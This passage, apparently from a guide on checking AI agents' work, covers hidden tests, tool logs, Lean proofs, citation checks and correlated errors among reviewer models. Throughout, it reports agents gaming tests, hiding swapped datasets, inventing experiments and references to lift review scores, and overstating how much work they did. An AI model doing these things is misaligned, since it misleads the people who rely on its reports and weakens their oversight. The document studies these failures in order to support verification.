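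Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between the two scores reward hacking. That label is too broad, because deliberate exploits were rare and most failures were features that did not work together. Hidden tests are useful to the person receiving the work for both kinds of failure. They matter most on large programs, because the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Giving the agents more time to search did not reliably close the gap.

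Patches (proposed changes to existing code) can pass hidden tests and still be rejected by a project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, and 265 of these patches had passed them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

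Some of those patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which tests rarely check. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the share is probably lower now, but a patch can still pass the tests without being acceptable.

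In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked only at behaviour that a test can demonstrate, and used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. They collected 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each patch, an AI agent listed the requirements in the task description, looked for any that the patch might violate, and wrote tests for them. It kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and the patch failed it. A second agent then checked the tests against the task description and rejected any that required more than it did.

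Of the 4,487 patches, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the new tests. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose developers had written its tests to avoid such weaknesses. DeepSWE supplied four fifths of the failures, so the overall rate mostly reflects that benchmark. The overall rate also depends on how a language model read each task description, but some failures are unmistakable. One task required a compressed file to be smaller than another, and the original test compared only their lengths. The patch passed by cutting the end off the file, which made it unreadable.

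The agent reads the patch before writing tests, but only to decide where to look. It takes the expected answers from the task description, so the method conflicts less than it may seem to with the advice to hide the code from the test writer. It also found far more failures than adding tests in advance. On the three benchmarks where the researchers compared the two approaches, an existing method that strengthens a test suite before seeing any patch found 9.9% of the failures. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that examined a random sample of patches for each task and reran the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72.4% of the failures for 15.4% of the cost, but the full procedure confirmed only about half of the patches that the cheaper version flagged.

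Most companies have no reference solution to validate new tests against. For important work, they can still follow the rest of the procedure, as long as a person or a separate model session checks each failing test against the specification before anyone rejects the work.

### What to show, what to hide and what to report back

The agent should see every rule and at least one example of each, because examples settle names, formats and error types that it would otherwise have to guess. The hidden tests should apply the same rules to different values. For the money-splitting function, the division could look like this:

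| Rule | Visible test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Parts add up, differ by at most one cent, extra cents go first | 10 cents, 3 people: [4, 3, 3] | 100 cents, 7 people: [15, 15, 14, 14, 14, 14, 14] |
| Fewer than one person is an error | 10 cents, 0 people | 10 cents, −1 people |
| A negative total is an error | −10 cents, 3 people | −1 cent, 1 person |

For anything larger than a function, most of the hidden tests should combine features. Showing the agent some tests that combine features may also help, but the evidence is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

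A hidden test must never enforce a requirement that the agent has no way to see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a test that required an exact warning message, which the original developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from past code changes are often too strict in this way, because developers wrote them to validate one particular solution. Whoever writes a hidden test should be able to name the rule it is based on before using it.

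Hidden tests also have to be kept where the agent can't access them. Cuadron and Gupta ran theirs in a separate container (an isolated software environment) that received only the code the agent had committed. Ghosh stopped the agent's container, copied out the files, and tested the copy. The final run should include the organisation's own copy of the visible tests, so that any edits the agent made to its copy have no effect.

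The next choice is how much to tell the agent when a hidden test fails. Cuadron and Gupta told it nothing in their main experiment, because they wanted to know whether agents could recognise their own failures. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) gave a single line with the verdict, the number of the first failing test and a score. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) used a helpful compromise. It split each contest problem's tests in half at random, gave detailed feedback from the public half only, and counted a solution as correct only if it passed both halves.

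Even if the agent is told only that it "failed", letting it keep trying makes defective work more likely to pass. Suppose that every version it submits is defective, and that each has an independent 10% chance of passing the hidden tests. The chance that at least one passes is 10% with one submission, 19% with two and 57% with eight. Real revisions resemble one another, so the chance would usually rise more slowly, but the hidden tests still become a weaker check with every attempt.

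A reasonable default is to tell the agent only that its work failed and let it try one repair. This helped in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, and it gives the agent little information for fitting its code to the tests. If the second attempt fails, a person should look at the work. They can tell the agent which rule it broke without revealing the test, since the agent already has the rule.

A test stops being hidden once the agent, or any later agent on the same project, can see its input and expected answer, whether in feedback, a log file or a bug report in the repository. The test can still be useful as a visible one, but a new hidden test for the same rule should replace it. Hidden sets can also gradually become less reliable through repeated verdicts. To check for this, the organisation can occasionally write a new set from the same rules and run both sets on recent work. If 95% of deliveries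 pass the old set but only 80% pass an equally difficult new one, the old set is no longer a fair sample of the specification and needs replacing.

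## Requiring evidence that others can check

Tests can only check work that runs, but agents also deliver reviewed contracts, tables of results and surveys of research. For this work, an organisation can ask for verifiable artifacts instead of the agent's own account of what it did.

### From a summary to a proof

Suppose an agent has to read 500 invoices and add up the overcharges. It reports that it read all 500 and found $18,400. The table ranks the evidence it could offer for a claim like this, starting with the kind that relies most on the agent.

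| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own summary | What the agent claims | Whether any of it is true | Minutes to read, but confirming it can mean redoing the work |
| A log recorded by the tools the agent used | Which files it opened, which commands it ran and what came back | Whether it drew the right conclusions | Seconds for a program to search, hours for a person to read |
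| A script that anyone can rerun | That this code and this data produce the reported result | Whether the data is complete and the method is right | Computing time, plus someone to read the code |
| A proof checked by a program | That an exact statement holds in every case it covers | Whether it is the statement that the owner wanted | Computing time, plus an expert to read the statement |

An agent's summary is still a useful guide to the work, and it is more believable when the agent admits a gap than when it claims success. Claude Opus 4.5 usually admitted to unfinished work when Greenblatt asked it directly, so agents should have to state in every report what they left out. Any gap they admit saves the reader time, though their saying that nothing is missing proves very little.

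The ranking depends on who made the record, not on what it looks like. The "verification" documents that Schwartz received were summaries, because the agent had written them. The software that runs the agent should write the log and keep it where the agent can't edit it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system built partly on this principle. Its coding agent could read and edit files but not run programs. A separate part of the system ran each experiment, so the agent could not claim that crashed code had worked.

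A program can compare the names of the 500 invoice files with the names in the log. If only 496 appear, the agent never opened the other four. The same comparison would have exposed the agent that opened 11 of 80 files. But it can't show how carefully the agent read each file. An agent that opened a 12-page invoice may have used only the first page. Agents also often write one script to process a whole folder, so the log shows only a single command. The script should then print a line for each invoice with the amount it found, so that a person can compare some of the lines with the originals.

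Rerunning the script on the original invoices checks whether it produces the $18,400. A script could simply print that number, so it also helps to raise one overcharge by $100 and check that the total rises by $100. But rerunning a script also reproduces any mistakes in it. For example, Miyai and colleagues' agent had to improve a method for telling familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The evaluation code supplied images in batches that each contained only one kind, and the agent's code adjusted the scores within each batch, which produced a false improvement. Rerunning the code would have reproduced that improvement, but a specialist would have recognised the error immediately.

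A proof covers every case included in the statement it proves. For the money-splitting function from the section on independent tests, somebody could prove that the parts add up to the total for any sum and any number of people from one upwards. This statement is also true of the faulty version, which returns an empty list for zero people, because it excludes that case. Most office work has no exact statement to prove, so a log or a script is usually the best evidence available.

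### What a finished paper leaves out

In September 2025, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the final product. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to a finished paper. They looked for four pitfalls:

- **Inappropriate benchmark selection:** choosing easy data sets to make a method look good.
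- **Data leakage:** letting the test data influence training, which inflates the score.
- **Metric misuse:** reporting whichever measure makes the result look best.
- **Post-hoc selection bias:** trying many experiments and reporting the one with the best test score.

To detect leakage, the researchers randomly changed 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test data. A properly trained and tested method could then score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it made itself, rather than training on the test data, and its papers sometimes failed to mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two runs and did not disclose this in either paper.

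Selection bias was harder to see from outside, because a reader who sees only the winning experiment cannot tell how the system chose it. Each system compares its own experiments and picks the most promising. Luo and colleagues gave the selection step five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 then picked the candidate with the weakest training results in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before the reversal.

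The researchers then built an auditor from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions on what to look for. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted examples by hand. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Pitfall | Recall, paper alone | Recall, with logs and code | False-alarm rate, paper alone | False-alarm rate, with logs and code |
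|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. With the logs and code, it was right 74.0% of the time, but false alarms would still be a serious problem in practice. If 10% of an organisation's projects had a pitfall, about 22% of the auditor's warnings would be correct with the logs and code. With the paper alone, about 11% would be correct, hardly better than picking projects at random.

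Part of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the experiment. They planted leakage by changing the code and logs, so the paper may have contained no sign of it. They also added the logs and code at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. A newer model would probably make better use of both, but no model can detect leakage from a paper that contains no sign of it.

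Miyai and colleagues found the same limit in a system they had developed. When they compared its papers with its code and results, they found that the papers described secondary experiments that had never taken place, even though the writing agent had explicit instructions not to do this. The inventions tended to appear in the supporting analysis, where even a human reviewer could easily miss them, rather than in the main results, which are easier to check.

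Feedback from an AI reviewer made the problem worse during development. When the reviewer flagged a draft for having too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what that part contributes), the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. An invented experiment can read just like a real one, so reviewers need the result files to compare with the paper.

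Forbidding the agent to invent data was not enough to stop it. A clear, structured summary of what each experiment had tested and found helped more, although some invented data still got through. An organisation could go further and require reports to cite the file and line each number came from. A program could then look up each number and flag any that don't match the source.

### What a proof checker can settle

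On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

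About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The three withdrawn papers had none, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. This is what one would expect if the checking worked, because a sign error in a Lean proof would normally cause a step to fail. But the evidence is weak, since all three withdrawals came from a single error and more than half of the papers had no code. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the results without Lean code might contain errors.

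Releases of this size make a strong case for machine-checked evidence. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. Specialists can't read research papers nearly as fast as a model can produce them at that price. Besides the three withdrawals, Leech and colleagues counted 14 papers that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

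Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to compare that statement with the theorem in the paper. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A version in Lean can look correct but use Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero satisfies the equation, so the formal statement is false. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of the weaker statement.

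The formal statement may also cover only part of the paper. Xena counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not confirm the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who knew only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

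In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the papers also state that there are infinitely many such counterexamples, which goes beyond the theorem that Lean checked.

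Comparing the statements can be quick or very slow. One of the October papers is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and relies on a standard definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library. For an earlier OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file that lists the twelve main results, where to find each one and which axioms it uses, so a checker has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. By contrast, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions because Mathlib did not yet contain them. An error in any relevant definition could change what the statement means.

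Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that people had still not run the necessary checks systematically, but that there was no reason to expect the checks to fail.

Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena post's author to examine the 13 million lines. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most proofs are far smaller. The recipient should run any code from an agent in an isolated environment, because it could delete or change files.

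The next thing to check is the list of axioms, the statements that the proof assumes. An agent that can't prove a difficult step may assume it instead. In a Lean community discussion, Rute (2025) allowed that an axiom might stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but estimated that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A single command lists the axioms a proof uses. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to use it to distinguish a full proof from one that depends on unproved assumptions.

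Proofs can also exploit quirks of Lean, or even a bug in its core, and Lean had such a bug in 2026. In December 2025, Rute described Comparator, a tool meant to catch such tricks, as in beta at best. By August 2026, noze was listing it among the checks anyone could repeat on OpenAI's release.

Asking for this kind of evidence is becoming more reasonable. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) provides instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model formally verify their own papers. A formal proof may soon be a normal request for organisations that commission mathematical work or critical algorithms. The request should name the theorem that the proof must cover.

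### Sources that exist and support the claim

A proof checker does not examine how a paper treats earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports complaints that a set of OpenAI results from summer 2026 fell short of academic norms, a separate question from whether the proofs were correct.

References need their own checks, because agents sometimes invent them. In Miyai and colleagues' project, the writing agent occasionally gave real papers the wrong authors or added nonexistent papers to the bibliography while revising a paper. Sometimes it created a new bibliography file and cited from that. The developers then fetched every new reference from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and told the agent to cite only from a file of verified references. None of the three final papers cited a source that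 did not exist.

Invented references may also reach published work. In July, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed a news report that an award-winning scholar of Korea was accused of using citations fabricated by AI. The accusation may be wrong, but anyone could quickly check whether the cited works exist by searching a database.

Confirming that a source exists does not show that it supports the claim. Miyai and colleagues' final papers still cited real papers where they were irrelevant. The agent had worked from summaries of their abstracts, which contained too little information to cite them properly.

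Suppose a report cites Konstantinou and colleagues for the claim that AI-written tests find only a quarter of software bugs. Their paper exists and contains a figure of about 25%, but the claim is wrong because that figure covers only deliberately hard faults and mostly small models.

The agent should therefore supply, with each important claim, full details of the source, the exact passage it relied on, and the page or section where the passage appears. A program can do most of the existence test by looking up the source, comparing the authors, title and year with the database entry, and searching the text for the passage. A failed search is a reason to check by hand, since databases have gaps and scanned pages can be hard to search.

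The program should also check whether a journal has retracted the paper. A report in the AI Incident Database describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

The support test requires judgement. A person, or a model session that did not write the claim, reads the passage and the surrounding text and decides whether the passage justifies the claim's exact wording. The surrounding text matters because even a word-for-word passage can mislead. Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* describes a human error of this kind. A book published in 2025 attributed a passage in a court ruling to the biochemist Michael Behe because its author had misread it as a direct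 quotation. New York University Press withdrew the book and said it was destroying all remaining copies. A text search would have found the passage in the ruling, but seeing that the words were not Behe's required reading the ruling.

Reading every passage in a long review may take too long. The existence test is quick enough to run on every reference, and a person can then apply the support test to the claims that affect the conclusions and to a few others chosen at random.

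### What to ask for

The original instructions should include the request for evidence. An agent can easily record what it does as it works, but a record reconstructed afterwards is only another summary. Whatever the task, the agent should also list anything it skipped, could not finish or did differently from the instructions.

| Task | Evidence to demand | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The exact version delivered; the commands to build and run it; a list of changed files, including tests; a table linking each rule to its test | Build that version on a clean machine and run the organisation's own copy of the tests. Look at every changed or deleted test. |
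| Data analysis | The original data, or a pointer to it; one script that produces every table and chart; the number of records before and after each step, with reasons for removals; a log of all the analyses tried, including unreported ones | Rerun the script from the original data and compare the results. Change an input and see whether the output responds. Ask someone who knows the field to read the method. |
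| Literature review | The searches used and their dates; a list of sources included and rejected; for each important claim, the source, passage and page | Look up every source and check for retractions. Search for each passage. Read the passages behind the main conclusions in context. |
| Bulk file task | A row for every file with its status, the finding and the line or page that supports it; the log recorded by the agent's tools | List the files before the agent starts, then have a program compare that list with the rows and the log. Open some files, including ones where the agent found nothing. |

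## How often two models miss the same mistake

Even when the evidence is good, a reviewer must judge whether a method suits the data or whether a passage supports a claim. A second model can do much of this cheaply, but its review is useful only to the extent that it notices mistakes the first model missed. Separate authors often make the same mistakes without any contact.

### Separate programs that fail together

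Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on a million random inputs.

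Twenty-three of the programs were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. The published statistics imply that if the failures had been unrelated, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs.

Programs from different universities also failed together, so shared teaching does not explain the result. In one part of the task, a program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offered is that testing removes many individual slips and leaves the mistakes that people share. The same may happen when AI work passes through several checks, so the defects that reach the last reviewer are probably harder than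 average for anyone to find.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were unrelated. Many of the programs confused the smallest circle that encloses three points with the circle that passes through all three. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. Combining three programs by vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

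Using different models also seems to help. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model, but still much more often than they would by chance, especially on edge cases. A vote among three programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were unrelated, compared with 27% when all three programs came from one model.

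### Calculating the shared misses

A shared miss is a defect that two checks both fail to notice. Three numbers determine how common shared misses are:

shared-miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) × √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *m*₁ is the share of all defects that the first check misses, and *m*₂ is the share that the second misses. Their product is the share that both checks would miss by chance. If each check misses 10% of defects and the misses are unrelated, 1% of defects get past both.

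The rest of the formula adds the overlap caused by similar weaknesses. The correlation *ρ* (rho) is 0 when the misses are unrelated and rises the more the two checks tend to miss the same defects. It can reach 1 only if both checks have the same miss rate. Each square root is a standard deviation, which measures how much a check's result varies from one defect to the next. Multiplying *ρ* by the two square roots converts it into a share of defects.

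Suppose the first check, perhaps the agent's own check before delivery, misses 10% of defects. An organisation could add one of four reviewers:

| Reviewer | *m*₂ | *ρ* | Overlap by chance | Overlap from correlation | Shared misses | Share of the first check's misses that it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, same family | 10% | 0.36 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 58% |
| Equally good, different family | 10% | 0.26 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 67% |
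| Better, same family | 5% | 0.36 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 71% |
| Weaker, different family | 20% | 0.26 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 49% |

The last column shows how misleading a reviewer's overall recall can be. The equally good reviewer from the same family finds 90% of all defects, but only 58% of those that got past the first check, which are the ones it was meant to find.

A reviewer's skill can matter more than whether it comes from a different model family. The better same-family reviewer leaves fewer defects than the reviewer from another family with a 10% miss rate, and the weaker reviewer leaves the most. With these correlations, a same-family reviewer with a miss rate of about 6.6% does as well as a reviewer from another family with a miss rate of 10%. A reviewer from another family loses its advantage over a same-family reviewer with a 10% miss rate once its own miss rate rises above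 about 15%. These figures assume that the correlation stays the same as skill changes, which it may not.

Correlation between the checks' misses can also matter a great deal. If one check misses 10% of defects and another misses 5%, they both miss 0.5% of defects if their misses are unrelated, and 5% if the first misses everything the second does.

### What a different family is worth

The two correlations in the table come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The researchers gave 15 open models from five families a fixed set of true and false statements and counted how often two models accepted the same false statement. For the main results, they used a linear probe instead of the models' written verdicts. The probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from each model's internal activity whether a statement was true.

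The errors of two models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for two models from different families. But pairing models from different families only reduced the share of false statements that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, it reduced the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The make-up of the sample explains part of this. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so these models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Leaving them out removed the rise. Shared errors were then 8.4% both within and across families with that probe. With the original probe, they were still higher within families (9.8%) than across them (8.9%).

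The formula explains most of the rest. With the original probe, the models wrongly accepted about a fifth of the false statements, so chance alone produced an overlap of about 5%, whether or not the two models came from the same family. Pairing models from different families could reduce only the part due to correlation, which fell from 4.9% to 3.8%. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing the families doesn't help much in predicting how a particular pair will perform.

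Accuracy made a larger difference in the same study. The probes shared fewer errors than the models' own yes-or-no answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%) because they made fewer errors overall, even though their errors were at least as correlated.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer advantage when the solver and verifier came from different families. One model, the solver, answered a problem, and another, the verifier, reasoned through the problem and the answer and judged whether the answer was correct. The study covered 37 open models, 21 of them in the main comparison, and nine sets of problems ranging from Sudoku to general knowledge. It measured the verifier's gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the verifier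 accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

Gains from verification were largest when the verifier came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers that they or models in their family had produced. Verifiers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the solver's answers were more similar to their own.

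Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, perhaps because they had already checked it while solving the problem. Qwen3 models rechecked their work unprompted in 96% of answers, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Two features of the comparison make the family advantage harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, so some of their cross-family pairs share a developer. The comparison also doesn't separate differences in family from differences in skill. When a strong Qwen3 model checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker, and their mistakes may be easier to catch. *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a 2026 trial of second-model review, could not separate the effects of family and skill either.

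The two studies probably differ mainly because of what the models had to judge. Gorbett and colleagues used statements that neither model had written, so neither had a prior answer. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that the errors were concentrated on statements that were hard for every model. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the wrong answers came from the solver's own reasoning. A model that accepted a faulty argument while writing it may well accept it again, and a closely related model may too. A model from another family is less likely to share the tendency that produced the mistake.

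Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output, and that this still needs testing. Their same-family pairs always consisted of two different models, so the study has no figure for a model checking itself, the case in which Lu and colleagues found the least benefit.

That missing figure could change which reviewer is the better choice. Suppose the worker's own check misses 10% of defects and a fresh session of the same model would also miss 10%. If the correlation between their misses is above about 0.46, the fresh session leaves more defects uncaught than the weaker outsider in the table, even though the outsider misses twice as many on its own.

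Reviewing an agent's work is closer to judging a solver's answers than to judging fixed statements, so it makes sense to choose a reviewer from a different model family than the agent's. The fixed-statement results are more relevant when an organisation adds a second reviewer and neither reviewer did the work. In that case, the new reviewer's skill deserves more weight than whether it comes from a different family than the first reviewer.

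Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one, but checking a fact from memory takes much the same knowledge as stating it. A model reviewing factual work therefore needs the sources, whichever family it belongs to.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce a match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

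These percentages describe how often two models give the same wrong answer, whereas *ρ* depends only on whether both are wrong. They matter when people look for errors by comparing two models' answers, because the comparison doesn't reveal an error that both models make identically.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, and an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy with about 5 points more. On the larger leaderboard, the corresponding figures were about 7 points for a shared company and about 1 point for accuracy. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that the models are different. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions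 that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

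In the same study, nine models judged answers without access to the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which could be scored, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the similarity caused the preference.

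The models in both studies are now old. If the trend has continued, newer models miss fewer mistakes, but their misses are more correlated. Suppose the miss rates of two models both fall from 20% to 10% while *ρ* rises from 0.26 to 0.50. The share of mistakes that both models miss falls from 8.2% to 5.5%, but the second model now catches only 45% of what the first one misses, down from 59%.

### When the reviewer is too weak

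A small model from another family is an attractive reviewer because it costs little to run. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find mistakes in work by strong models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent math competition problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in those solutions, and the researchers compared the experts' grades with the verdicts of 29 models.

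Weak verifiers approved nearly every step. The published scores imply that Llama 3.3 70B found about 10% of the wrong steps, GPT-4.1 about 14%, Claude Sonnet 4 about 44% and GPT-5 at least 79%. A reviewer that finds only 10% of wrong steps can't help much, even if its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks, and its approval may give people false confidence.

How well the models caught errors also depended on which model had made them. GPT-5, Gemini and Sonnet 4 all caught Sonnet 4's errors most easily, while Sonnet 4 struggled to catch errors from the two stronger models. Gemini did worst on its own errors, consistent with the results on self-checking. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, even though it belongs to a different model family, so that difference did not make the errors easy for it to catch.

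A reviewer doesn't need to be able to do the whole job perfectly. On most problems, each of the three models judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problem. That score includes correct steps that the model rightly approved, so it is only partly a measure of how well the model catches mistakes.

Giving a reviewer more time to reason can also help. When gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, reasoned at length, its score rose from about 60 to 71 out of 100. A majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the same model made no meaningful difference, probably because the verdicts shared many misses.

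### Choosing a reviewer

A sensible default reviewer is a model from a different family that is at least as good at the kind of work under review. If the strongest available model did the work, the organisation may have to choose between a weaker model from another family and a fresh session of the same model. General results can't settle that choice, because it depends on both models' skill and on the correlation between their errors, which varies widely from pair to pair.

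Even many reviewers can all miss the same mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. With three or more reviewers, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) concludes that the only reliable way to measure this is to count the shared failures directly.

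Direct counting also works for a single new reviewer, and it avoids estimating *ρ*. The organisation collects past work with defects that its existing check missed, gives the work to each candidate without saying what was wrong, and counts how many defects each one finds. The result is the figure in the last column of the table. The trial should also include some sound work, to measure false alarms.

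If one candidate scores 67% on 100 such defects and another scores 58%, the difference could easily be chance, while 71% against 49% would be fairly convincing. A trial of this size can therefore rule out a weak reviewer, but it probably can't detect the modest benefit of using a reviewer from a different model family.

Defects from random deep audits are a fairer sample than those that users happened to notice. The ones users noticed may be easier to catch, which would make every candidate look better than it is.

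An organisation without a collection of known defects can still detect some shared errors with a method that Gorbett and colleagues tested. Two reviewers are each given a statement and its opposite in separate sessions, such as "the report includes all 500 invoices" and "the report leaves out at least one of the 500 invoices". If both reviewers accept both statements, they have made at least one error in common, because one of the statements must be false. The method gives only a minimum, because it misses cases where both reviewers accept the false statement and reject the true one.

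Whichever method it uses, the organisation should repeat the trial when it replaces either model. The overlap depends on both models, so a new version of the worker can make an unchanged reviewer less useful.

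## Running a review by a second model

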